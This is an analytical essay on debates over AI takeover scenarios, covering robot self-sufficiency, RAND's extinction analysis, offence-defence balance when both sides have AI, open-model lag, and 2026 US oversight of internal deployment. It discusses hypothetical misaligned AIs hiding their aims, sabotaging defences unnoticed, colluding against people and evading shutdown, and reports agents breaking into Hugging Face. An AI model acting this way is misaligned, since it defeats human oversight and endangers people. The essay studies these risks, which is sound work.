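Others dispute that models have even matched human forecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human score comes from a single exercise in 2024, so models that keep improving are being compared with a fixed score. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is sound, and the institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026. On the forecasting site Metaculus, professionals still lead individual AI systems, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. The same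 article questions claims of parity based on past events, because information about the outcome can leak into the test.

In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander accepts reports that AI has caught up with the best human forecasters. He argues that the proof will be large profits on prediction markets and the stock market rather than academic papers.

Some evidence favours an error floor in forecasting. For market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August had reliably beaten that price. An AI entry from Cassi AI and the superforecasters' median came closest. If neither the best people nor the best AI can improve on the market, perhaps little room for improvement is left. However, people set the market price and its accuracy can change, and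 later forecasters may be able to exceed a limit that today's forecasters share.

The forecasting prediction still holds, but by a smaller margin than when Narayanan and Kapoor made it in 2025. In a survey quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, superforecasters' median forecast was that AI would beat them on ForecastBench by 2028.

If the prediction failed, that would weaken the theory of an error floor more than it would make a takeover more plausible. An AI planning a coup mostly needs to know how particular people will react to its own actions, and it could learn that by reading their messages. Better information lowers the error floor for whoever has it, and public election forecasts are a poor measure of this advantage.

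### How fast robots could multiply

An AI would need people to run its factories until robots can do the work. Ajeya Cotra calls AI "self-sufficient" if it could keep growing its own population after every human had died, which requires mines, power stations, chip factories and robots to maintain them. In Cotra and Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she thinks AI will more likely than not become self-sufficient within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, sees less than a 10 per cent chance of this within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

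Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about whether robots lack good brains or good bodies. Cotra thinks they mostly lack good brains, which general progress in AI would supply. Lee thinks the human hand, with its dense sense of touch, is far ahead of any machine, and that durability matters even more. A human body works for decades, while a robot whose elbow motor wears out in a week is useless to most businesses. Lee also expects cheaper specialised machines to do 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs and leave the rest to people. Those people would be needed wherever the machines work, for example at a mine in Chile to deal with a jam.

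Thousands of humanoid robots already exist, but Cotra concedes that they are not very useful yet. She sees progress on robots' brains in a Google DeepMind project whose robots cope with slight changes in their surroundings. If that technology stagnated, she would expect self-sufficient AI to arrive later. Lee gives more weight to small delivery robots, which he had written about six years before the interview. They worked well and needed no breakthrough, but they are still not everywhere, perhaps because of repairs and low profits. He would change his mind if cheap, durable humanoids spread quickly. Even clumsy hands would be enough, because people could redesign machines to have bigger knobs.

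The number of robots is the other constraint. Cotra takes current production to be 10,000 humanoid robots a year. In AI 2027, production reaches a million a month by the end of 2028, which is 1,200 times Cotra's figure, or about ten doublings. The table shows how long it would take to reach that rate, and to build the 100 million to a billion robots that Lee considers necessary to replace human labour.

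| Production doubles every | Years to a million robots a month | Years to 100 million built | Years to a billion built |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 10 | 13 | 16 |
| 6 months | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 3 months | 2.6 | 3.7 | 4.5 |

Doubling production every year would roughly match Lee's own estimate of 10 to 20 years from a working prototype to a full robot workforce. In AI 2027, production reaches a million robots a month only 13 months after Agent-5 arrives. Reaching that rate from 10,000 a year would require production to double every five or six weeks. If factories were already making a million a year, for example because governments had converted car plants, doubling every three and a half months would be enough.

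Once robots build robots, the time it takes the stock of robots and factories to double depends on how much new equipment it makes and how long that equipment lasts. Let g be the amount made in a year, as a multiple of the existing stock, and L the equipment's lifetime in years. If equipment wears out at a steady rate, the stock grows at g − 1/L a year and doubles in 0.69/(g − 1/L) years. With g = 1 and L = 5, it doubles in about ten months. With L = 2 it takes 17 months, and with L = 1 the stock only replaces itself and never grows. Lee's complaint about elbow motors is therefore an objection to the robot economy as a whole. Better designs could raise both g and L, but nobody has run such an economy, so any value for g is a guess.

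Alexander admits that industry has more barriers than software. He expects AI to help overcome them by solving engineering problems and by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. Persuasion would help most with permits, but it can't make concrete set faster.

### New technology as a way round

Robots may not be an AI's only path to physical power. Cotra thinks that very intelligent systems might direct laboratory work on tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, and she doesn't think anyone can put the chance very low. Lee suspects that such machines would take decades to develop. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but not about how difficult particular technologies are to build. It proposes picking one technology, defining it exactly, stating what the AI can do and then working out what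 development would take.

Much of the difficulty is learning from the real world. Lee thinks that if every employee of the world's chip factories vanished, leaving only machines and textbooks, restarting the factories could take decades, because thousands of specialists know settings that nobody has written down. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that more general systems will learn new tasks by trial and error.

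Alexander also argues that learning can require little experience. Self-driving cars took more than 20 years to develop, but some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. An AI that learned as efficiently as a teenager would need far fewer experiments. It would still have to wait for each experiment to finish, so development would be faster but not instantaneous.

### Killing everyone and taking control

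In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, Kaveh (2026), a physicist and science fiction writer, accepts that superintelligence is possible but objects that extinction scenarios devote tens of thousands of words to computer science and only two or three vague paragraphs to how the killing would happen. Kaveh argues that moving enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation would take a long time, and that a coordinated attack on every continent would be hard to prepare unnoticed.

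The objection about materials is strong against the dates in AI 2027, but the scenario's argument does not depend on those dates. The objection about detection is weaker, because the AIs in the scenario do not hide their factories. Governments want the robots and pay for them, and the AIs hide only what they intend to do with the robots.

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer describes how his team of three at RAND, an American policy research organisation, investigated whether AI could kill everyone. They began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for exceptions.

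The team did not consider nuclear war a plausible cause of human extinction. The world's 12,000 or so warheads could not hit everyone, irradiate all usable farmland or raise as much ash as the meteor that ended the dinosaurs. Engineered disease was a plausible threat, but isolated communities would be hard to reach, and even a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. The team also found a less familiar threat, industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. A few hundred million tonnes, less than the mass of plastic made each year, could make the planet uninhabitable if an AI had them produced without inspectors finding out.

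Vermeer's team concluded that causing human extinction would be immensely difficult but not impossible for an AI, and would require four things. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that conquerors rarely kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. Once in control, an AI could take as long as it liked over whatever it did next. Three of the four requirements are indeed easier to meet for taking control than for causing extinction.

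| What RAND says extinction needs | Whether taking control needs it too |
|---|---|
| An aim of killing everyone | No; almost any ambitious aim is a reason to want power |
| Control of the key physical systems | Yes, directly or through the people who run them |
| People who help and keep quiet | Only until the AI is too strong to stop |
| The ability to carry on without people | No, as long as people keep working |

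The Netherlands surrendered to an army that had already invaded and could bomb the next city. The few deaths show that little violence was necessary once that force existed, but they don't show that a small force would have been enough. Obtaining such a force would remain difficult for an AI. Without robots, it would have to gain the use of a human army, so persuasion and delegated authority matter more than factories in the early stages.

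Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. If automation cut that number to a few thousand, an AI could rely on a small group of willing or coerced helpers, and everyone else's refusal to work would no longer stop it. Lee thinks a few thousand is far too low. But he expects that, a decade or more before robots can do everything, an AI could in theory run a society of people who wear cameras and follow instructions through earpieces, though he hopes they would refuse.

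### The chess analogy

People who expect to lose to a superintelligence often compare facing one to playing a chess grandmaster. A beginner can't predict the grandmaster's winning move but can still be confident of losing. Similarly, they argue, being unable to describe how AI would take over is no reason to feel safe. Kaveh replies that the comparison ignores the friction and shortages that govern events in the physical world.

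The analogy is right on one point, that a list of failed plans is weak evidence that every plan would fail. RAND examined three kinds of catastrophe that its researchers could think of, and a more capable planner might find a fourth. The gases already surprised most readers.

Comparing an AI takeover to a chess game is misleading because chess players begin with equal pieces, so skill decides the game. A grandmaster with only a king and two pawns would usually lose to a beginner with all the pieces. People now hold nearly all the world's factories, weapons and power stations, and nobody knows how much extra ability would make up for that. Chess programs can also practise millions of games against themselves under complete rules, while no simulator of politics or chip manufacturing is accurate enough for an AI to perfect a takeover in private.

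In AI 2027, governments voluntarily give the AIs factories and authority before the conflict begins, which makes the chess analogy much more convincing. How well the analogy holds depends on how much people have handed over and on whether they have help comparable in strength to their opponent, which a lone chess player lacks.

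## Attack and defence when both sides have AI

People facing a hostile AI would have a better chance if strong AI were also working for them. Buterin bases his reply to AI 2027 on this possibility. The AIs in that scenario rely on disease, hacking and manipulation, and he argues that none of these would guarantee victory against people who also have advanced technology.

### Buterin's defences

In the race ending, Consensus-1 releases a dozen pathogens in major cities, lets them spread silently to almost everyone and then triggers them with a chemical spray. The plan works only if the pathogens reach nearly everyone before anybody notices. Buterin proposes slowing the spread and detecting it sooner. He estimates that air filters, ventilation and germ-killing lamps would cut transmission about fourfold, tests that tell people within hours that they are infected would cut it threefold, and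 a stronger immune response in the airways would cut it 1.5-fold. These multiply to 18-fold, and he puts the total at 10- to 20-fold. Sensors that read all the genetic material in the air could also detect a virus nobody has seen before, which ordinary PCR tests cannot do because they look for known sequences.

Buterin says this would stop even measles from spreading, but that depends on how many people the measures reach. Where nobody is immune, a person with measles infects about 15 others, and an outbreak shrinks only when that number falls below one. If a measure cuts transmission k-fold for a share c of people, a fraction 1 − c + c/k of the original transmission remains.

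| Share of people each measure covers | Combined cut in transmission | People infected per measles case |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.9-fold | 5.2 |
| 90% | 11-fold | 1.4 |
| 100% | 18-fold | 0.8 |

On these figures, measles starts to die out only when each measure covers about 97 per cent of people. Buterin argues that covering almost everyone by 2030, though it sounds unrealistic, is easier than what AI 2027 already assumes, because fitting buildings with filters and sensors is a smaller job than filling the countryside with factories. He admits that his measures do not address mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules) or mosquito-sized killer drones, but doubts that either could kill everyone so suddenly.

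A hacker needs flaws that the defender has not fixed. Buterin expects defence to win in the long run, because developers can run the same bug-finding AI on their code before they release it. He cites a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, but this is weak evidence because the trend comes from a survey compiled by an AI tool. He argues more convincingly from the scenario's own assumptions that if 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed cannot write code without exploitable flaws, then superintelligence is much less powerful than AI 2027 supposes. He expects bugs to persist where people struggle to define what software should do, or where security matters little, but not in the systems that keep people alive.

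Manipulation succeeds if the AI convinces enough people that they need no defences. Buterin would give everyone an AI that runs on their own device, is loyal to them and warns them about deception. Taiwan's Message Checker app already does a simple version of this by scanning messages on the user's phone. Getting such an AI to everyone would take too long, but he thinks it might be enough to equip politicians, civil servants and some programmers, because most of the scenario's important decisions fall within one election cycle.

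### Who would build the defences

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, sees no inconsistency in the scenario. He imagines that the leading companies buy, join or crush their competitors during 2028, so the cures for cancer and ageing come almost entirely from the AIs of OpenBrain and DeepCent, which share misaligned goals. A commenter there, abramdemski, points out that Buterin's defences would come from these AIs too. The AIs could fail to develop a defence that could stop the takeover, or supply a poor version of it.

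This reply largely defeats Buterin's comparison between filters and factories, which shows that such a world could make enough filters but not that anyone independent of the attacker would make them.

Tom Davidson asked whether the AIs could hold back defences without being detected. He suggested that OpenBrain's staff, who do not want to die, could ask their AI for the 50 most promising defences and have human experts write a separate list. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had missed, the staff would have evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo answered that the AI could fund many defensive projects generously and neglect only the few that threatened its plans. Some employees would suspect this, but they could not persuade the rest. He conceded that the outcome would be different if everyone at OpenBrain already distrusted the AI and wanted the defences.

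Sabotage would also be easier in fields where flaws are harder to detect. A technician with a particle counter can tell whether an air filter works, but a deliberate flaw in an operating system could stay hidden for years.

Having more AI companies would not necessarily make a takeover less likely. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, expects misaligned superintelligences to cooperate against people and divide the gains, even if different companies built them. Davidson thinks one of them might do better by informing on the others, because people can offer it a deal that courts would uphold, while AIs plotting a coup have little reason to trust one another's promises. Finnveden doubts that people would offer enough, or that they could judge which AI was telling the truth once all of them were far more capable than humans.

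Kokotajlo accepts much of Buterin's case. He agrees that building a single dominant AI is dangerous, that hostility to open models carries risks and that later timelines would leave more time for defence. He also suspects that a real conflict would be messier than the scenario's. But he thinks surviving the first attack would not be enough. France, for example, could protect its power grid from hackers and still lose to the robot armies of the United States and China.

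Buterin's argument therefore depends on defenders having a trustworthy AI that is almost as strong as the attacker's. Kokotajlo thinks a six-month lag would probably be too long. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but at least one of their AIs would have to be aligned, and he expects the extra work of aligning it to take more than three months. Davidson considers a six-month lag acceptable because he thinks installing physical defences and taking over the world would both take years.

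### How far behind the followers are

Among the AI models that trail the leading ones, the gap has been measured best for open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these, so defenders could use them without the leading company's permission. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between open and closed models also roughly indicates the gap between China and the United States.

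Evaluators usually measure the gap by finding when a closed model first reached an open model's level. Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, did this in 2026, as did Epoch AI in *Open-weight models* and a blogger called yaroslavvb in *How far behind is open-source AI?*.

| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
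| Epoch AI, May | General | Best models since January | 4 |
| CAISI, mid-2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| yaroslavvb, mid-2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 |
| CAISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

On general ability, the shortest of these lags is close to Kokotajlo's three-month standard, but the latest figure for hacking is about twice that. The true lag may be longer, because developers can tune a model to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones. For example, when the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). Epoch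 AI's broader measure still placed it half a year behind.

These comparisons also leave out models that companies use only internally. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview fifteen weeks before the public got a model of the same class. If that interval is typical, an open model three months behind the best public model is six or seven months behind the best internal one.

A measured lag doesn't show whether a model is trustworthy either. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards let it help build software exploits and that it refuses fewer sensitive biology questions than American models do. An open model is independent of the leading company, but it may be misaligned in its own way, and attackers can download it too.

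### How an explosion would widen the gap

In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity, Buterin himself explained why a small lead might not stay small. The ratio between leader and follower stays the same if every AI improves exponentially, but it increases if growth is faster than exponential. In his worst case, one developer makes a sudden discovery and uses it to make all the other discoveries first.

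In a calculation by Chan and colleagues, software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. Suppose a follower takes the same path as the leader but starts three or six months later.

| Months since the leader automated its research | Leader's advantage, 3-month lag | Leader's advantage, 6-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6x | 2.5x |
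| 12 | 2.5x | 5x |
| 17 | 12x | 43x |

The follower stays the same number of months behind throughout the table, but by the end the leader's software is many times as efficient as the follower's. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one this way, for example in cyberspace. The advantage would be smaller if the speed-up were limited, or if leaks, theft or published research let followers skip steps.

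Today's lags are therefore a poor guide to the lags during a takeoff. Buterin admits that his argument holds under fast progress only if the followers share in that progress.

### What changes as both sides invest more

Equal AI on both sides would not necessarily produce a stalemate. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, examined what happens when attackers and defenders both increase their efforts. One of their models counts zero days, which are software flaws that the attacker has found and the defender has not. If a program has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random, then the expected number of zero days is:

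A × (N − D) / N

The table shows the result for a program with 100 flaws.

| Flaws the defender finds | Zero days if the attacker finds as many | Zero days if the attacker finds twice as many, up to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 18 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

More effort on both sides helps the attacker at first, because attacker and defender rarely find the same flaws. Later it helps the defender, who begins to run out of flaws to fix. The last two rows support Buterin's view, because a defender who has found nearly every flaw is almost as safe from a stronger attacker as from an equal one.

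But the model assumes that enough effort will uncover any flaw. If five of the hundred are too subtle for the defender's weaker AI to recognise, those five stay open no matter how long it searches.

Garfinkel and Dafoe also found that defenders gain when both sides tend to discover the same flaws. AI systems with similar training might find the same flaws, so the similarity that makes collusion between AIs more likely could also make software safer.

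The advantage switches from attack to defence if fully protecting any one point stops an attack there and the defender can eventually protect every point. Missile defence probably fails the second condition, because interceptors get in one another's way. If so, when both sides double their missiles, about twice as many get through. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to later research.

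### Evidence from hacking

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 so that they could secure their software before attackers had anything similar. An earlier Claude model had helped Mozilla fix 22 security bugs in one release of its Firefox browser. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 271 in another, according to its post *The zero-days are numbered*. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* puts the total for April at 423, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits the company's improved methods of directing the models as well as the models themselves.

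Fixing bugs one at a time never proves that none are left. Formal verification gives a stronger guarantee, because a computer checks a mathematical proof that the code has a particular property. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, accept that AI may let some well-equipped companies verify all their software, as Buterin's prediction about the long run requires. But they argue that most companies are far from this, because they depend on old software and have too few security staff.

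A fix protects only the people who install it, and attackers can study it to find the flaw. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and the model turned 8 of them into working attacks on unpatched browsers. From 21 patches for the core of Windows, it built 8 attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Anthropic's public models could also build such attacks with their safeguards switched off, but fewer. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, built working attacks from Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

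Many organisations take weeks or months to install security updates. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing them within two weeks. The WannaCry attack of 2017 did more than $4 billion of damage, although Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier. In the same year, hackers stole the records of about 148 million Americans from the credit agency Equifax through a flaw that the company had failed to patch on one old system. An audit had warned Equifax about its patching years before.

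Murphy and Stone argue that such organisations have escaped mainly because skilled attackers are scarce, and that AI removes this scarcity. They also object to applying Garfinkel and Dafoe's result to these organisations, because more investment eventually favours the defender only if the defender invests, and these organisations usually wait until after a serious attack.

Murphy and Stone predicted in 2025 that AI would make cyberattacks far more common. Criminals can leave much of the work to an AI system, and people with little technical knowledge can launch attacks too. AI also hides clues that investigators use to trace attackers, such as reused malware and the attackers' working hours, so more people may take the risk. Few of these attacks need a technical breakthrough, because attacks on poorly defended organisations often succeed when the organisations are slow to patch software or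 rely too much on individual employees.

Mozilla had better AI than its attackers, whereas in AI 2027 the attacker has the best AI. The Hugging Face incident is closer to that scenario. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. A model several months behind the leaders was therefore useful against a leading company's agents, although the agents still obtained private information. Hugging Face also has unusual technical expertise. The same article quotes a critic's warning that a hospital, unlike a ransomware gang, cannot change its tactics in a week.

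### Evidence from biology

Chan and colleagues expect defence to keep pace with attack in cyberspace, where both can move at the speed of AI, but not in biology. Citing a RAND report of August 2025, they explain that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each recipient.

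Suppose an attacker infects 1,000 people in each of a dozen cities and the number of cases doubles every three days. If nothing slowed the spread, the disease would reach the whole world in about two months. An AI that designed a vaccine on the first day would save some time, but factories and clinics would still have to supply billions of people within weeks.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that a very capable model may struggle to find cures for toxic agents that a somewhat weaker model designed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase that advantage.

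These arguments mostly concern defences that begin after an attack. Buterin relies more on filters and lamps that are already running when a pathogen arrives and work without anyone identifying it. Garfinkel and Dafoe's conditions suggest why this matters. There are too many possible pathogens to prepare a vaccine against each one, but there are far fewer routes into the body, and the defender could in principle protect the air in every building. Pathogens that spread through food, water or insects would need other defences.

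Chan and colleagues cite RAND's *Building a defense-in-depth biosecurity strategy for the AI era* (August 2026) when they urge governments to fund better medical countermeasures. Defence in depth means using several layers so that one failure is not fatal. Clean air complements medicines, for example, because filters slow an outbreak while factories make the vaccine.

The technology for clean air exists, so the main obstacle is getting people to install it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligence would kill everyone, notes in the discussion of Buterin's essay that even Covid-19 did not lead to massive investment in defences against the next pandemic.

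### How nearly equal the defender must be

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions whether it is useful to ask which side the balance favours, partly because "balance" can refer to the cost of attacks, the damage they do or how likely they are. For assessing takeover scenarios, it is more useful to ask how far the defenders' AI could be behind the attackers', which differs between domains.

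Defenders whose AI is six months behind the attackers' could still be safe from hacking if they have already proved their critical code secure. A valid proof holds even against a stronger attacker, as long as it covers the right property and the hardware works as assumed. But for defenders who depend on patches, having AI as good as the attackers' is not enough if they take two months to install the patches.

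In biology, Davidson is right that six months matters little compared with the years needed to fit buildings with air filters. Filters also keep working against airborne pathogens however far the attacker's AI advances. But they could fail against a pathogen designed to spread by another route, and by then it would be too late to start building another defence.

Manipulation is the hardest case to judge. AI systems have persuaded people effectively in experiments, but nobody has measured how well a slightly weaker AI adviser protects someone from a stronger persuader. Whether people trust the adviser may matter more than how capable it is. Kokotajlo doubts that American leaders would accept an adviser built by DeepCent, even if it were the only one that could expose OpenBrain's AI.

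None of these defences would stop an army of robots. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* argues that technologies do not consistently favour attack or defence, and that peace depends more on statecraft than on inventions. In AI 2027, both governments give the same coalition of AIs control of their weapons. Finnveden suggests that a government could instead buy AI from several companies and put each in charge of different military units, so that no single system commanded them all. Kokotajlo expects the race with China to rule this out, because using several companies would slow the build-up and the government would already believe that OpenBrain's AI was safe.

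## What governments can see and stop

A government could have stopped the takeover in AI 2027 at several points, for example by keeping the AIs away from its weapons or by having Agent-4 shut down sooner. That takes state capacity, the ability to find out what AI developers are doing and change it in time. Officials must learn that a company is automating its research, understand what that means, have the legal power to act, decide soon enough and enforce the decision. Failure at any one step can make success at the others useless.

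| Step | AI 2027, race ending | Narayanan and Kapoor | AI 2040: Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Officials learn late, mostly from the company | AI becomes visible as people deploy it | Companies publish all their AI research |
| Understanding | Officials depend on OpenBrain | Regulators have years to learn from real use | Outside evaluators study the published research |
| Legal power | Washington has enough | Governments extend existing rules to new uses | An American-Chinese deal brings new controls |
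| Deciding | Fear of China outweighs the warnings | Slow diffusion leaves time | Both governments agree in 2029 |
| Enforcing | OpenBrain would have to stop its own model | Regulators act at many separate points | Inspectors monitor licensed data centres |

In the race ending of AI 2027, US officials fail to stop the takeover because they know little beyond what OpenBrain tells them and because they fear losing to China. The law does not prevent them from acting, since in the slowdown ending the government takes computing power from five companies and gives it to OpenBrain.

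Narayanan and Kapoor ask less of governments because they expect harm to arise where people use AI, such as in hospitals and banks, which already have regulators. But in the joint statement by Lifland and colleagues, both camps agree that governments need technical experts who can follow the industry, and that independent auditors should evaluate AI systems during training as well as at the end. They also agree that rapid AI improvement in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic.

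The last column describes Plan A, which the AI Futures Project recommends in *AI 2040* as a way for humanity to avoid both endings of AI 2027. Four of the five people who wrote AI 2027 also worked on *AI 2040*. Under the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and superintelligence is delayed until 2040. The group doesn't expect governments to adopt the plan, and treats only the effects of adopting it as predictions. Plan A is therefore compatible with the pessimism of AI 2027, and it describes the state capacity that governments lacked in that scenario.

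### What companies must report about internal use

When a company releases a model, officials can learn about it from customers, researchers, journalists and rivals. They have none of these sources when the company uses a model only for its own research. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compared how four sets of American and European rules, three enacted and one proposed, deal with this problem.

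California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both from late 2025, address the risks of internal use most directly. Each requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. Developers must review these assessments before they release a model or use it "extensively" themselves, and send officials a confidential summary every quarter. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours in either state if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York also requires developers to register, and California protects some employees who report concerns.

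Kwon and Casper find three main weaknesses in these laws. Neither law defines "extensively", so it is unclear when experiments with a model become use that requires a review. Each company decides which changes to a model are large enough to disclose. If a company assesses a model in January, then retrains it daily and connects it to new tools, the model may be far more capable by March even though no single change seemed important. Officials also receive summaries instead of the underlying test results, and they cannot independently check those summaries.

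A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand a company's code, training data and model weights. Officials would learn much more from these than from a summary, but they would first have to know which company to ask. The bill's ban on deploying a model without complying applies only when the developer releases the model outside the company, so a company could run a powerful internal system for years without triggering the ban.

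In Europe, it is an open question whether the law covers internal use at all, according to Pistillo (2025), who examines the arguments on both sides in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*. The Act applies to companies that put an AI system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". This seems to cover a company that gives a model to its own staff in Europe. Coverage is less clear if the staff and the data centre are in California, although Pistillo considers other ways the Act could apply, such as through the use of the system's output in Europe.

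The Act also exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper argue that this exemption should not cover AI that speeds up the development of commercial models. Even if they are right, a company does not have to submit its detailed report on a general-purpose model until it places the model on the market. For a purely internal model, officials mainly get a general description of the company's safety procedures, plus reports of serious incidents.

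Even with better laws, officials would have to watch an AI system that does research continuously, because it is in use while it is still being developed. The United States does this for nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data as it comes in. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider placing independent auditors inside some AI companies in the same way.

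Outsiders currently depend mostly on what companies volunteer. METR's assessment of Anthropic in October is the best public evidence of how much AI is speeding up a company's research. It relied on access that Anthropic granted and then on text that Anthropic redacted. LawAI, a research institute, argues that voluntary reports have not been enough. Mackenzie Arnold, who directs its work on American law, told a panel that governments need mandatory incident reports, the ability to investigate serious incidents and a better view of internal deployment.

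Governments would also need expert staff to understand the reports. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends that Congress give CAISI, the American government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year so that it can understand and respond to automated AI research.

### From a voluntary order to a forced withdrawal

The American government began the summer of 2026 with a plan for voluntary cooperation. President Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May but postponed it, saying he did not want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). AI 2027 gives its American president the same motive. By the time Trump signed the order on 2 June, the government's time to review a new model had shrunk from 90 days to 30, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking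 Government Review of AI Models*.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, lets developers offer the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners. It explicitly creates no licensing requirement. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models qualify. A model that excels at AI research but is average at hacking might therefore not qualify.

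Counting the days back from release also limits what officials can see. Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February, and selected partners received it on 7 April. If the order had been in force and Anthropic had offered the full 30 days, officials would have gained access on 8 March, only 12 days after internal use began. But if a company uses a model only internally for a year before release, officials may not see it for the first eleven months, and if the company never releases the model, the access period has no start date.

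The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the scheme would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part or 30 days were too short to find the risks. The order also relies on existing budgets, so it is unclear who will pay for some of the new work.

Ten days after the signing, the government stopped relying on cooperation. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including those on its staff, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for every customer.

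According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. The company believed that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration of the method exposing a few minor, already known software flaws, and found that other public models could detect them too. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but if its account is right, the government was able to act quickly before it had the expertise to assess the concern.

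About two weeks later, the government let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. On 30 June it withdrew the controls entirely, and access returned the next day. In a letter quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands. His explanation leaves open whether the risk had fallen or officials had overestimated it.

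The legal basis was also uncertain. The legal publication Lawfare says the directive was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) explains that these laws govern transfers of sensitive technology and the directive stretched them to cover merely using a model. A general licensing system would need firmer legal support. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that courts would quickly block one with no plausible basis in statute.

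The clause about Anthropic's employees may be the part of the directive most relevant to takeover scenarios, because for about two weeks it let the government decide which researchers inside the company could use its best model. But export law is a poor tool for stopping research. The directive did not bar American staff from using the models or limit how many copies of a model could work on its successor.

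### A licence in all but name

On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and on 8 July the government cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that OpenAI's consent was voluntary in name only, because the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The Center is a frequent critic of the administration, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about licensing.

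The administration had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. The Center for American Progress writes that officials reportedly finished it in early August but refused to publish it, while the law firm Spencer Fane writes in *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) that the administration missed the deadline. Both accounts could be true if officials finished a few days late. Either way, outsiders cannot check what standard a model has to meet.

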